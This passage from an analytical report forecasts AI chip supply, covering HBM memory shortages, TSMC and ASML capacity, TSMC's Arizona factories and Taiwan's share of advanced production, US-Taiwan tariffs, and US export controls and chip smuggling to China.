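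Memory makers can take some of that capacity from consumer electronics, where high memory prices are already reducing demand. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if shipments of consumer devices fell by a quarter, memory makers would have about 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary memory to spare, equal to nearly 80 per cent of the year's HBM demand. But each gigabit of HBM takes as much capacity to make as three or four gigabits of ordinary memory, so the spare capacity would meet only 20 to 27 per cent of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expect consumer shipments to fall by 10 to 15 per cent, and they think memory makers have already planned for this.

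The same comparison implies HBM demand of about 4.3 billion gigabytes in 2026. The 2025 market was $35 billion, or about 2.3 billion gigabytes at Epoch's price of about $15 per gigabyte. Growth would then be roughly 85 per cent, though the 2026 figure measures what customers wanted and the two numbers come from different firms. At 288 GB a chip and a 90 per cent packaging yield, 4.3 billion gigabytes would be enough for about 13.5 million packages.

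Memory makers also have less reason to favour HBM than before. Ordinary memory has become so expensive that its margins are close to or above those on HBM contracts. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) attributes SK Hynix's third-quarter growth to a sharp rise in sales of DDR5 for servers as HBM4 shipments began. The company's operating margin that quarter was 80 per cent. AI chip designers will probably have to pay higher prices to get more HBM in 2027.

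Each newer chip also needs more memory. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to carry roughly four times as much HBM as its predecessor, Rubin. A fixed supply of HBM would then be enough for about a quarter as many packages, although each would do more computing. Nvidia wants HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, and memory makers are struggling to reach that speed at acceptable yields.

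SK Hynix is expanding, but most of its new factory space will be ready only in 2027 or later. Its M15X factory was due to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, and the first phase of a larger site at Yongin goes into full operation in 2027. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the company plans to invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. According to Epoch, customers have offered to pay for new production lines.

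SK Hynix's chief executive said in July that 2027 would be the worst year of the memory chip shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The company expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. Samsung also expects the shortage to last for years (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). Both companies benefit when customers believe these forecasts, because worried customers sign long contracts. Still, 14 major buyers have signed agreements with SK Hynix, typically for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

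*Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) makes the opposite forecast. Both forecasts assume that memory makers will build a great deal of new capacity, and they differ mainly over whether AI companies will keep buying at the current pace. A glut of ordinary memory would help AI chip production, since memory makers would have wafers to spare for HBM. But if falling AI orders caused the glut, chip output would depend on demand rather than on any of these supply limits.

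### What TSMC is spending

TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. In October it kept that budget while raising its forecast for the year's revenue growth, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It said it was too early to give a figure for 2027 but expects to spend significantly more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years.

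Analysts have been raising their forecasts of TSMC's capital spending in 2027. In August, Bank of America forecast $78 billion, and the average among analysts was about $75 billion. By November the bank had raised its forecast to $83 billion, with a possible range of $80 billion to $90 billion, and the average had risen to about $80 billion, according to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*. The highest forecast, $90 billion from UBS, is 45 per cent above the midpoint of TSMC's 2026 budget.

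After TSMC's board approves a budget, the company orders equipment, and the new lines open one to two years after the approval, according to 謝 (2026), in *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元，美銀維持買進、目標價 3,100 元*, a summary of Bank of America's August report. In November 2026 the board approved another $41 billion, of which 56 per cent was for making advanced wafers. Most of that money can't raise wafer output before late 2027, and some of it won't until late 2028. A large budget for 2027 should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate for 2028 or 2029 and leave the estimate for 2027 almost unchanged.

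Buildings and clean rooms made up 35 per cent of TSMC's approved spending in the year to August 2026, down from an average of 47 per cent in 2024 and 2025. A rising share for equipment usually means buildings are nearly ready and new capacity is close. It also means TSMC will need more machines at the same time as its competitors and the memory makers do.

### Whether lithography machines are the next limit

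Dylan Patel argued in the March interview that ASML would be the main limit on AI computing by 2030. The most advanced logic and memory factories both need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Longport quotes Patel as calling clean rooms the biggest bottleneck for 2026 and 2027. Once chipmakers finish the buildings, they still need machines to fill them.

Patel first estimates how many EUV machines it takes to make a gigawatt of AI chips, meaning enough chips to draw a gigawatt of power. The figures here come from Kandek's (2026) notes on the interview. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin generation takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Each wafer passes through an EUV machine once for every layer printed with EUV, for a total of about 2 million passes. A machine running nonstop at 65 passes an hour completes around 570,000 a year, so making a gigawatt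 of chips in a year requires 3.5 machines.

About 300 EUV machines were in use in early 2026. If all of them had printed only AI chips and their memory, they could have supported about 86 gigawatts a year. Patel expected ASML to raise its output from about 70 machines a year to a little over 100 by 2030. The world would then have about 700 machines, enough for 200 gigawatts a year.

In July, after Patel's forecast, ASML (2026) said that it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to make 30 per cent more in 2027 and was looking into a further 30 per cent increase in 2028. With both increases, it would pass 100 machines a year in 2028, two years before Patel expected. The table applies Patel's ratio of 3.5 machines per gigawatt to ASML's plans, with an assumed stock of 300 machines at the start of 2026.

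| Year | New EUV machines | In use at year end | Growth in stock | Ceiling if all made AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 22% | 104 GW a year |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 23% | 129 GW a year |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 24% | 160 GW a year |

The ceilings are far above what the industry could really make for AI, since phones, PCs and ordinary servers need EUV machines too. But OpenAI wants to add a gigawatt a week, according to Kandek's notes. That would be 52 gigawatts a year, half of what all the world's EUV machines could support at the end of 2026.

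The growth column is more useful for forecasting. The stock of machines grows by less than a quarter a year, while the supply of several AI components has been growing by 70 per cent or more. AI chip production can grow faster than the stock of machines by taking over machines that now serve other products, but only for a few years, for the same reason that AI's share of 3 nm wafers can't rise much after 2027.

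Makers of memory and logic chips also compete for ASML's machines. ASML expected its 2026 system sales to grow by more than 75 per cent for memory and more than 25 per cent for advanced logic, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. If memory makers buy more machines to end the HBM shortage, fewer are left for TSMC. A simulation that treats HBM and logic production as independent would miss this connection after about 2027.

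By October, ASML's chief executive no longer expected planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fully meet demand, and said the company was looking for ways to exceed the 30 per cent increase in 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

EUV supply may not set a hard limit. ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, and demand for them was strong in the third quarter of 2026. Chipmakers can also redesign a process to need fewer EUV passes. TSMC did this with the second version of its 3 nm process, which has far fewer EUV layers than the first. Patel's ratio is for one generation of Nvidia chips and would change with the next. EUV supply looks like a serious constraint on growth from 2027 or 2028, but 200 gigawatts is too uncertain to use as a fixed ceiling.

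### Growth in chips and growth in computing power

Computing power can grow faster than the number of wafers because each generation of chips provides more computing power per wafer. Li found that the world's 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If AI got 72 per cent more logic wafers in 2027, as in the example above, computing power per wafer would have to rise by about half to keep up that pace. A gain of that size is plausible in the years when Nvidia switches from Blackwell to Rubin, because of the move from 5 nm to 3 nm. If wafer supply grew by only 40 per cent in 2028, computing power per wafer would have to rise by about 85 per cent that year, which seems unlikely without a large change in chip design.

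A slowdown in 2028 is therefore more likely than not if 3 nm remains the main node for AI. The uncertainty is mostly about how much 2 nm capacity AI chips will get. TSMC's 2 nm capacity is growing quickly, and some AI chips are already moving to it, including the main computing dies of AMD's MI400. But phone makers are moving to 2 nm too, and they may get many of the early wafers.

### Electricity and data centres

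A shortage of electricity or data-centre space leaves finished chips in storage and limits how much AI a country can run, but it does not directly stop factories from making chips. Developers can usually build data centres faster than chipmakers can build factories, and Patel argued that the United States would have enough power. TSMC has sent staff to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and in October it said the results were good.

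Investors were less confident. Ganglani reported in the same month that SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since the middle of the year, partly because of delays in data-centre construction. Over a few quarters, such delays can reduce chip production, because companies with chips they can't plug in will eventually order fewer. Forecasters can mostly ignore electricity when estimating production for the next six months, since those chips are already being made, but they have to account for it in a forecast for 2028.

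## How much advanced production is in Taiwan, and how much can move to the United States?

At the end of 2025, factories in Taiwan made well over four-fifths of the world's most advanced logic wafers and packaged about nine-tenths of its AI chips. TSMC is building a large second base in Arizona, but only one factory there is in production, and most of the AI wafers made there are still shipped across the Pacific for packaging.

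### Taiwan's share under different definitions

The most quoted figure for Taiwan's share, 92 per cent, comes from a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association. It refers to capacity for logic chips below 10 nm in 2019, when South Korea had the other 8 per cent. For 2022, the same two organisations put Taiwan at 69 per cent and South Korea at 31 per cent. Both figures predate TSMC's production in Arizona, and the 10 nm cut-off includes older processes that the newest AI chips don't use.

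Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of world production at 5 nm and below at about 90 per cent in 2025, including its Arizona factory. By Epoch's method, the world produced about 360,000 such wafers a month in the last quarter of 2025. If Arizona made 20,000 to 30,000 of them a month, it accounted for 6 to 8 per cent of the total, which leaves 82 to 84 per cent for Taiwan.

With a cut-off of 3 nm, Arizona no longer counts, because TSMC made all its 3 nm wafers in Taiwan in 2026. Taiwan's share of output is probably higher than its share of capacity, because TSMC's advanced lines are full and its competitors' lines have had spare capacity.

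Akimitsu's 90 per cent figure for packaging is also the share of a company, TSMC, but TSMC does its CoWoS packaging only in Taiwan, so Taiwan's share is at least as high. It may be a little higher, because another Taiwanese company, ASE, takes some of TSMC's overflow.

| Measure | Date | Taiwan's share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic capacity below 10 nm | 2019 | 92% |
| Logic capacity below 10 nm | 2022 | 69% |
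| Logic capacity at 5 nm and below, all TSMC sites | 2025 | about 90% |
| Logic capacity at 5 nm and below, factories in Taiwan | End of 2025 | 82–84% |
| TSMC's 3 nm output | 2026 | 100% |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | 2025 | about 90% |

### TSMC's Arizona factories

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 for a $12 billion project. The company says the plan now under way includes six logic factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, and in July 2026 it said it intended to build several more.

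TSMC's first Arizona factory has made 4 nm wafers since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Those yields settle an early doubt about whether American factories could match Taiwanese quality. In July, more than 18 months after it opened, the factory was profitable but still increasing its output, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

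The second factory will make 3 nm wafers. TSMC has finished the building and is installing machines, and in October it brought the start of volume production forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张. Chen reported that machines would reach the third factory in September 2027 and that site preparation for the fourth had begun. On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on the fifth, which has no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

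TSMC has not published dates for the later factories, but its record allows an estimate. It broke ground on the third factory in April 2025, and machines should arrive 29 months later. At the second factory, volume production starts about nine months after machines arrive. The same gap would put the third factory's opening 38 months after groundbreaking, in mid-2028. The table applies the same 38 months to the fourth and fifth factories.

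Wafer numbers are harder to find. On its website TSMC promises only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month for the whole campus, but it used to be more specific. In 2020 it planned 20,000 a month for the first factory, and in 2022 it expected the first two together to make more than 600,000 a year, or at least 50,000 a month. That implies about 30,000 a month for the second, and the table uses the same figure, as an assumption, for each later factory.

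| Factory | Node | Status in December 2026 | Start of volume production | Full capacity (wafers per month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | In production | Late 2024 | 20,000 |
| Second | 3 nm | Machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 | 30,000 |
| Third | 2 nm family | Under construction | Mid-2028 (estimate) | 30,000 |
| Fourth | 2 nm family | Early construction | Mid-2029 (estimate) | 30,000 |
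| Fifth | 2 nm or newer | Ground broken | Early 2030 (estimate) | 30,000 |
| Sixth | 2 nm or newer | Planned | After 2030 (estimate) | 30,000 |

AI chips will get only part of this production, because some goes to phones and other devices. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that Apple is getting 100 million chips a year from the site. If all of them were phone processors of about 110 mm², a wafer would give around 500 good ones, and Apple would need 200,000 wafers a year, or nearly 17,000 a month, which is most of the first factory's planned output. Apple also buys much smaller chips for watches, so its real use is probably lower.

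### The return trip to Taiwan for packaging

On these figures, 3,000 to 13,000 Arizona wafers a month were left for all other customers in 2026, depending on whether the factory's capacity was 20,000 or 30,000. Nearly all the AI wafers among them had to go to Asia, mostly Taiwan, for packaging. Even 5,000 logic wafers a month would make about a million B300-type chips a year, at the yields used earlier.

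TSMC confirmed in April 2026 that it had started early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). A packaging plant is simpler than a wafer factory, so production in 2028 or 2029 seems likely. Amkor, an American company, is building its own plant nearby and plans to start production in early 2028.

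These plants will have to be large. A logic wafer holds 31 pairs of B300-size dies, of which 18.6 work at a 60 per cent yield, and a packaging wafer holds 16 packages. If the second factory made only AI chips of this kind, its 30,000 logic wafers a month would need about 35,000 packaging wafers a month, roughly TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024.

Until then, production in Arizona gives American buyers little protection from a crisis over Taiwan, because there would be nowhere to package most of the dies made there. Even with packaging in Arizona, the chips would need HBM from abroad, mostly from South Korea.

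### Construction time and cost

TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* reports that TSMC's first Arizona factory took nearly five years to reach production, compared with about two years for a typical factory in Taiwan. The five years seem to run from the announcement in May 2020. Construction began in April 2021, so building and equipping the factory took about three and a half years. The estimate of 38 months for later factories is only slightly shorter.

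TSMC still builds factories faster in Taiwan than in the United States. It planned to start work on a 1.4 nm factory in Taichung on 5 November 2025, with trial production in 2027, according to AnySilicon's *TSMC to Break Ground on 1.4nm “A14” Fab on November 5* (2025). TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* gives 2028 for mass production, between two and just over three years after the planned start. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm factory in Tainan, which it expects to start production in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months after the announcement, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). TSMC began its fifth Arizona factory two months after the Tainan announcement, but that factory will probably open almost two years after the Tainan one.

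The difference in cost matters less. Overseas factories were reducing TSMC's gross margin by 1 to 2 per cent in 2025, and the company expected the effect to grow to 3 to 4 per cent in later stages, according to a summary of its October 2025 earnings call (VectorShift, 2025).

Suppose the loss is 3 percentage points when overseas factories bring in 15 per cent of revenue. Each dollar of overseas sales then costs 20 cents more to produce than a dollar of sales from Taiwan (3 ÷ 15), and TSMC would have to charge about 20 per cent more per wafer to recover it. The logic in a B300 costs about $1,050, at $17,500 a wafer and 16.7 good chips per wafer. A 20 per cent increase adds $210 to a chip that sells for at least $38,000. AI companies would hardly notice the increase but phone makers would, which is one reason to expect AI chips to take a growing share of Arizona's wafers.

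### What the investment pledges buy

TSMC raised its pledge for Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026. The larger plan includes 12 factories and packaging plants, four more than before, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

TSMC's official total for its US investment is $265 billion, and a forecaster should use that figure because TSMC will be spending the money. A higher figure appeared after TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion at a ceremony on 4 December. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported a potential total of $365 billion, the figure President Trump gave. The same day, a TSMC spokesperson said that Wei meant the $100 billion already announced in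 July and that the total was still $265 billion (Reuters, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). The White House still repeated the higher figure. The choice of figure makes almost no difference to production forecasts before 2030, because a factory begun in early 2027 would open in the spring of 2030 at the earliest.

Most of the pledged capacity is probably years away. At a plausible $24 billion a year, or 30 per cent of the worldwide budget that analysts expect for 2027, TSMC would take about 11 years to spend the $265 billion it has pledged in Arizona. It has already spent some of the money, but the smaller $165 billion plan also ran beyond 2030, according to Phoenix Business Journal.

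If all four additional plants make logic wafers, the campus will eventually have ten logic factories, able to make about 290,000 wafers a month under the assumptions above. If two of the four are packaging plants, the total falls to 230,000, and there is no date for reaching either total.

TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. The company says about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nm and below will be in Arizona once all the announced factories are complete, according to the City of Phoenix. TSMC gave the same percentage in April 2025, when its Arizona plan was $100 billion smaller, most likely because its plans for Taiwan have since grown about as fast. In October it said it would build 13 advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad, according to 张.

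The 30 per cent figure also excludes the 3 nm and 5 nm families, which TSMC makes mostly in Taiwan. If 2 nm and newer nodes made up half of TSMC's advanced capacity, and Arizona had 30 per cent of that half and 10 per cent of the rest, Arizona would have 20 per cent of the total.

### The trade deal and chip tariffs

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed on a trade deal that lowered US tariffs on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would provide $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment. (Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026) gives the guarantees in New Taiwan dollars, apparently by mistake.) The Commerce Department describes TSMC's July pledge as a result of this deal, so adding the $250 billion to TSMC's $265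 billion would count some of the money twice.

The deal also set out how Taiwanese chipmakers could avoid future chip tariffs. While a company builds new US capacity, it can import up to 2.5 times that planned capacity without paying them. The allowance falls to 1.5 times once construction finishes, which gives companies an incentive to keep building new factories. If TSMC were building capacity for 60,000 wafers a month, it could import the equivalent of 150,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction and 90,000 afterward.

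By September, the United States had imposed only a narrow chip tariff, a 25 per cent charge from January 2026 on certain advanced AI chips, which exempted chips going to American data centres. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was still planning a much broader tariff that month. It would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

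A broad 25 per cent tariff would add about $10,000 to the price of a $40,000 chip, whereas making the logic in Arizona would add $210. So even a low tariff would lead AI companies to ask for American wafers, but it would not make the factories open sooner. Its effect also depends on whether a die made in Phoenix and packaged in Taiwan counts as American under customs law.

Lutnick said in the same month that the United States was heading towards 40 per cent of world chip production and could reach 50 per cent by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. He also said the January deal called for Taiwan to move 40 per cent of its chip production to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, had called that goal "impossible" in February, according to Taipei Times.

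The factory schedule supports Cheng. If world capacity at 5 nm and below reaches about 510,000 wafers a month in 2028, 40 per cent of that would be more than 200,000. TSMC's Arizona factories should be making about 58,000 a month by the end of that year. Intel and Samsung would have to supply the remaining 145,000 or so, several times what their new American factories are likely to make.

### Taiwan's limits on moving technology abroad

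Taiwan's government wants to keep TSMC's newest technology on the island, both to support the economy and to give other countries that depend on Taiwan more reason to defend it. In late 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which overseas factories may use only technology at least two generations behind the newest in Taiwan.

How strict the rule is depends on what counts as a generation. When Arizona starts making 3 nm wafers in 2027, Taiwan will be in its second full year of 2 nm production. If 3 nm and 2 nm are consecutive generations, Arizona will be only one behind. TSMC's plan fits the rule only if A16, an improved member of the 2 nm family, counts as a separate generation, which would put Arizona two behind.

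The same question arises for A14, TSMC's 1.4 nm node. TSMC plans to make it eventually at its Arizona campus, alongside 4 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm chips, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). TSMC expects volume production of A14 in Taiwan in 2028. Under N-2, Arizona would have to wait until two newer generations were running in Taiwan, which probably means the 2030s.

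The rule does not yet seriously limit AI chip production in Arizona, because AI chip designers adopt new process generations late. Nvidia's Blackwell chips used a process from the 5 nm generation five years after that generation entered production, and Rubin uses 3 nm more than three years after it entered production. An Arizona factory one or two generations behind Taiwan can therefore still make current AI chips. The rule would become a serious limit if designers began to adopt each new generation in its first year or two, as phone makers do.

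### Intel and Samsung as alternatives

Intel began volume production on 18A, its most advanced process, in Arizona at the end of 2025. Press reports at the time put the new factory's full capacity at about 10,000 wafers a week, or 40,000 a month, though actual output was much lower. Intel also does advanced packaging in New Mexico, which TSMC does not yet do in the United States. Intel's planned Ohio site will not add any output before 2030 or 2031, according to the schedule the company gave in 2025.

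Samsung is equipping a 2 nm factory in Taylor, Texas. Its main announced customer is Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 for its next generation of AI chips.

Nvidia or Google could not switch to either company quickly. Engineers design a chip for one foundry's process, and moving it means redoing much of the layout, making new masks and testing the result, which usually takes more than a year. Both foundries have also had trouble with yields on recent nodes, which matters especially for large AI dies. Intel's packaging is easier to adopt because it can join dies that TSMC has made. For the next few years, Intel may do more to reduce dependence on Taiwan by packaging TSMC's dies than by making dies itself.

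According to 张, TSMC confirmed in October that it was assessing US sites outside Arizona, including in Texas, and discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project. TSMC insists on operating any such factory itself. Taking over a finished building could save it a year or more of construction.

### The US share in 2028 and 2030

The estimates below cover logic wafers at 5 nm or smaller, including Intel's 18A, and use yearly averages. World supply was about 3.8 million wafers in 2025, or 317,000 a month. If supply grows 17.5 per cent a year, it will reach about 514,000 a month in 2028 and 709,000 in 2030. That rate is a little below the expected growth in the stock of EUV machines, because memory makers are taking more of the machines and newer nodes tend to need more EUV layers per wafer.

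In the central case, each new Arizona factory opens on the date in the table above and takes 18 months to reach full capacity. In the low case, every factory after the first opens a year late. In the high case, they open on time and reach full capacity in nine months. The figures for Intel and Samsung are guesses based on the size of their buildings and how hard it is to win customers.

| Wafers per month, yearly average | Low | Central | High |
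|---|---|---|---|
| 2028: TSMC Arizona | 21,000 | 40,000 | 53,000 |
| 2028: Intel and Samsung in the US | 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| **2028: US share of world supply** | **6%** | **14%** | **20%** |
| 2030: TSMC Arizona | 74,000 | 108,000 | 124,000 |
| 2030: Intel and Samsung in the US | 20,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| **2030: US share of world supply** | **13%** | **22%** | **29%** |

TSMC, Intel and Samsung are unlikely to all do badly or all do well, so a reasonable range is 9 to 17 per cent for 2028 and 17 to 26 per cent for 2030.

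Four assumptions each move the central estimate of the US share in 2030 by two to five percentage points. A one-year delay in Arizona lowers it by five points. An extra 30,000 wafers a month from Intel and Samsung raises it by four, as does a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month instead of 30,000 at each new TSMC factory. The share is 25 per cent if world supply grows by 15 per cent a year, and 20 per cent if supply grows by 20 per cent a year. The US share could therefore fall below the central estimate if TSMC builds faster in Taiwan, even if it meets every date in Arizona.

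The US share of finished AI chips will be lower, because American packaging starts later and from a smaller base. It will probably be under 5 per cent in 2028. If American plants can package 20,000 wafers a month in 2030 and the world total is 250,000, the US share that year will be 8 per cent, and each additional 10,000 wafers a month packaged there would add four percentage points.

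## What do export controls stop China from making and buying?

A Chinese company that wants AI computing power can buy Chinese chips, import foreign chips under licence, buy smuggled ones or rent chips in another country. Different US rules limit each route, so a forecaster needs to know which part of the forecast each rule changes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of these rules. The United States claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology, so BIS can restrict memory made in South Korea and wafers made in Taiwan.

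The main measure used in export controls on chips is total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Date of rule | What it covers | Main threshold | Number it changes in a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
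| October 2022 | Chips | TPP of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 GB/s | Imports |
| October 2022 | Chipmaking machines | Chinese factories making logic at 16/14 nm or below, or DRAM at 18 nm or below | Node, wafer output and yield |
| October 2023 | Chips | TPP of 4,800, or less for chips with high performance per mm² | Imports |
| December 2024 | HBM, and more machines | Memory speed above 2 GB/s per mm² | Finished packages |
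| January 2025 | Foreign foundries | Logic at 16/14 nm or below, with exemptions | Dies made abroad |
| January 2026 | Chips (a relaxation) | TPP under 21,000 and memory speed under 6,500 GB/s | Licensed imports |
| November 2026 | Data centres that serve Chinese companies | Total TPP of 12 million | Rented chips |

### Machines, memory and foreign foundries

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has not licensed one. Chinese factories can reach 7 nm and somewhat below by using repeated DUV exposures, but some layers need three or four exposures. The extra steps reduce the number of wafers a factory can finish and add chances for defects.

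These two effects multiply. Huawei's 2025 chip had dies of about 6.65 cm². By the simple yield formula used earlier, 51 per cent of them would work at 0.1 defects per cm² and 26 per cent at 0.2. If the extra exposures doubled defects in this way and also cut wafer output by a third, the factory would make about a third as many good dies. Engineers can recover some of that yield with practice, so forecasters should let yield improve over time even if the rules stay the same.

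BIS added HBM to the controls in the Federal Register rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. The rule lowers the HBM ceiling in the formulas above, so it can hold down Chinese output even if foundry yields improve. But it exempts memory already attached to a logic chip, as a reader pointed out in a comment on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology.

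The January 2025 foundry rule deals with dies made abroad. Huawei had been barred from TSMC since 2020, but Chinese companies could still order through third parties, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Foundries must now presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip unless they have good evidence that it isn't. One accepted form of evidence was a reliable count of fewer than 30 billion transistors, about a seventh of the number in a B300. CSIS notes that the rule can also block ordinary chips whose designers can't supply the paperwork. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the exemptions according to where the designer or its parent company is based.

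A forecast of Chinese production should therefore assume almost no new AI dies from foreign foundries after January 2025. It should include a separate line for dies and memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the rules took effect.

### How Nvidia designed chips around the limits

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test, which barred the A800 and H800 as well.

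Nvidia then made the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below 2,400, the lowest limit that applied to a chip of its size and speed. The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but it could read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than an H100, so it was quite good at running models, though poor at training them.

The US government closed this route with the April 2025 licence requirement described earlier. The Trump administration reversed the decision that summer, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying H20s, so within about three months Chinese pressure had replaced US controls as the main limit on sales. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

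### The H200 and its three gatekeepers

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with a rule under which it decides licence applications for such chips case by case. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify (Federal Register, 2026).

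The exporter has to show that sales to China won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the government can also collect a 25 per cent tariff on the chips because they pass through the United States.

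The rule also limits shipments of a chip to China to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. IFP estimated in March that this would allow up to a million chips, which implies American sales of about 2 million. The cap stops growing once American customers switch to newer chips, so it is more like a one-time allowance than an annual quota.

A million H200s would have taken some supply from other buyers. At 141 GB each and a 90 per cent packaging yield, they would have used about 157 million gigabytes of HBM, or 3.6 per cent of the demand estimated earlier for 2026. The same memory would have been enough for about 490,000 B300s, with a combined speed of 1.2 million H100e.

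Actual sales were far smaller. In July, Li (2026) reported in the trade paper DIGITIMES that more Chinese buyers had American licences but deliveries were still negligible (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first known deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August, after Beijing began to grant import licences case by case.

Each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice, that meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run them. At about 1.4 kW per chip,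 including its share of the server and cooling, 100,000 H200s would need 140 megawatts.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H200) to China in the quarter to October 2026. If each chip sold for $25,000 to $30,000, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, less than a tenth of IFP's maximum.

On 17 November, Nvidia executive Colette Kress said that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China and that its sales forecast included none, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia had not announced any new shipments by early December.

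Nvidia's forecast of no data-centre revenue from China is weaker evidence than it looks. The company made the same forecast in August, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, and then sold $2.4 billion there that quarter. But this time it says it has stopped shipping, and the politics have turned against sales. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Analysts quoted in *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expect hearings and tighter export laws while the White House tries to keep relations with Beijing stable. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, Rhodium Group considers a middle path more likely than either deal-making with China or strict enforcement.

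Licensed chip sales to China in 2027 need the consent of the US government, the Chinese government and Nvidia. A reasonable guess is a 65 per cent chance of almost no sales, a 30 per cent chance of about 350,000 chips (the latest quarterly pace continued for a year) and a 5 per cent chance of a million. The average across these outcomes is about 155,000 chips.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have probably brought far more computing power into China than licensed H200 sales have. The SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the smuggled total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips.

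The 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips would be about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kW each, or 750,000 Blackwell chips at 2 kW each, equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. Either figure is several times IFP's estimate of China's own output for 2026, which was about a quarter of a million H200-equivalents. But the smuggled total built up over several years, so it isn't an annual rate.

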